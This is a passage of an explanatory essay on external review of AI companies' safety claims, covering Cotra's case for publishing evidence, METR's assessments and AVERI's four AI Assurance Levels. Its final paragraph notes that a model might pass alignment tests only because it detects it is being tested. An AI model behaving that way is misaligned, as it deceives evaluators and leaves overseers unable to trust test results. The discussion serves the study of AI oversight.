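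Penalties also require a statement specific enough to be false, and companies' claims about risk are often too vague for that, as Cotra complains. A court could more easily find that "all 16 participants answered the question" was a lie than that "the risk is very low" was one. Reviewers could help by asking companies to break broad conclusions into specific factual statements and sign those.

Cotra would rather outside investigators produce new evidence and publish as much of it as possible than concentrate on verifying companies' claims. Readers would still have to trust the investigators' honesty, but not their judgement. Publication would also show which investigators are competent, and make it harder for a company to get away with hiring a friendly one. Her example is METR's investigation of the Hugging Face attack, which included an appendix on its methods, but not its prompts or code.

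She is right that there is too little evidence, but the two kinds of work overlap more than she suggests. METR had to produce a lot of new evidence to show that "less than two" was too confident. Publishing the evidence is harder than producing it, as the redactions in METR's November assessment showed.

### Assurance levels

The AI Verification and Evaluation Research Institute (AVERI), a non-profit that promotes outside audits of AI companies, has proposed a scale to help readers quickly tell how much trust a review required. *Frontier AI Auditing* (2026), by AVERI's founder Miles Brundage and colleagues, defines the scale's four AI Assurance Levels.

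At level 1, outsiders audit a particular system for a limited time and with limited access to private information, much as in the evaluations that companies already arrange. At each higher level, auditors get deeper access and rely less on what the company tells them. Level 4 requires continuous verification that would work even if the company tried to deceive the auditors. This is meant to be strong enough for an international treaty, where each country has to assume that the others might cheat.

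The scale would show differences between reviews that a company can currently describe in the same way, as "independent external review". Jurkovic and colleagues read only Anthropic's internal report for their October 2026 review, so it would rank near the bottom. METR's November assessment drew on internal data and interviews, so it would presumably rank higher, even though readers of the public version can see less of the evidence.

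A level measures how thoroughly the auditors could investigate, not what they found. Neither a level 3 audit nor the lack of an audit shows whether a model is dangerous. Companies may be tempted to advertise the level anyway, as some do with security certificates, so auditors should always publish it next to their conclusion. Giving a separate level for each major claim would also help, since an auditor might have excellent evidence that the company ran its tests as described and almost none about what the report left out.

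Even level 4 mainly addresses deception by the company. Auditors could have every document, every log and unlimited interviews and still not know whether a model passed its alignment tests only because it detected that it was being tested. To find out, they would need better tests, or long records of how the model behaves when nothing suggests it is being tested.
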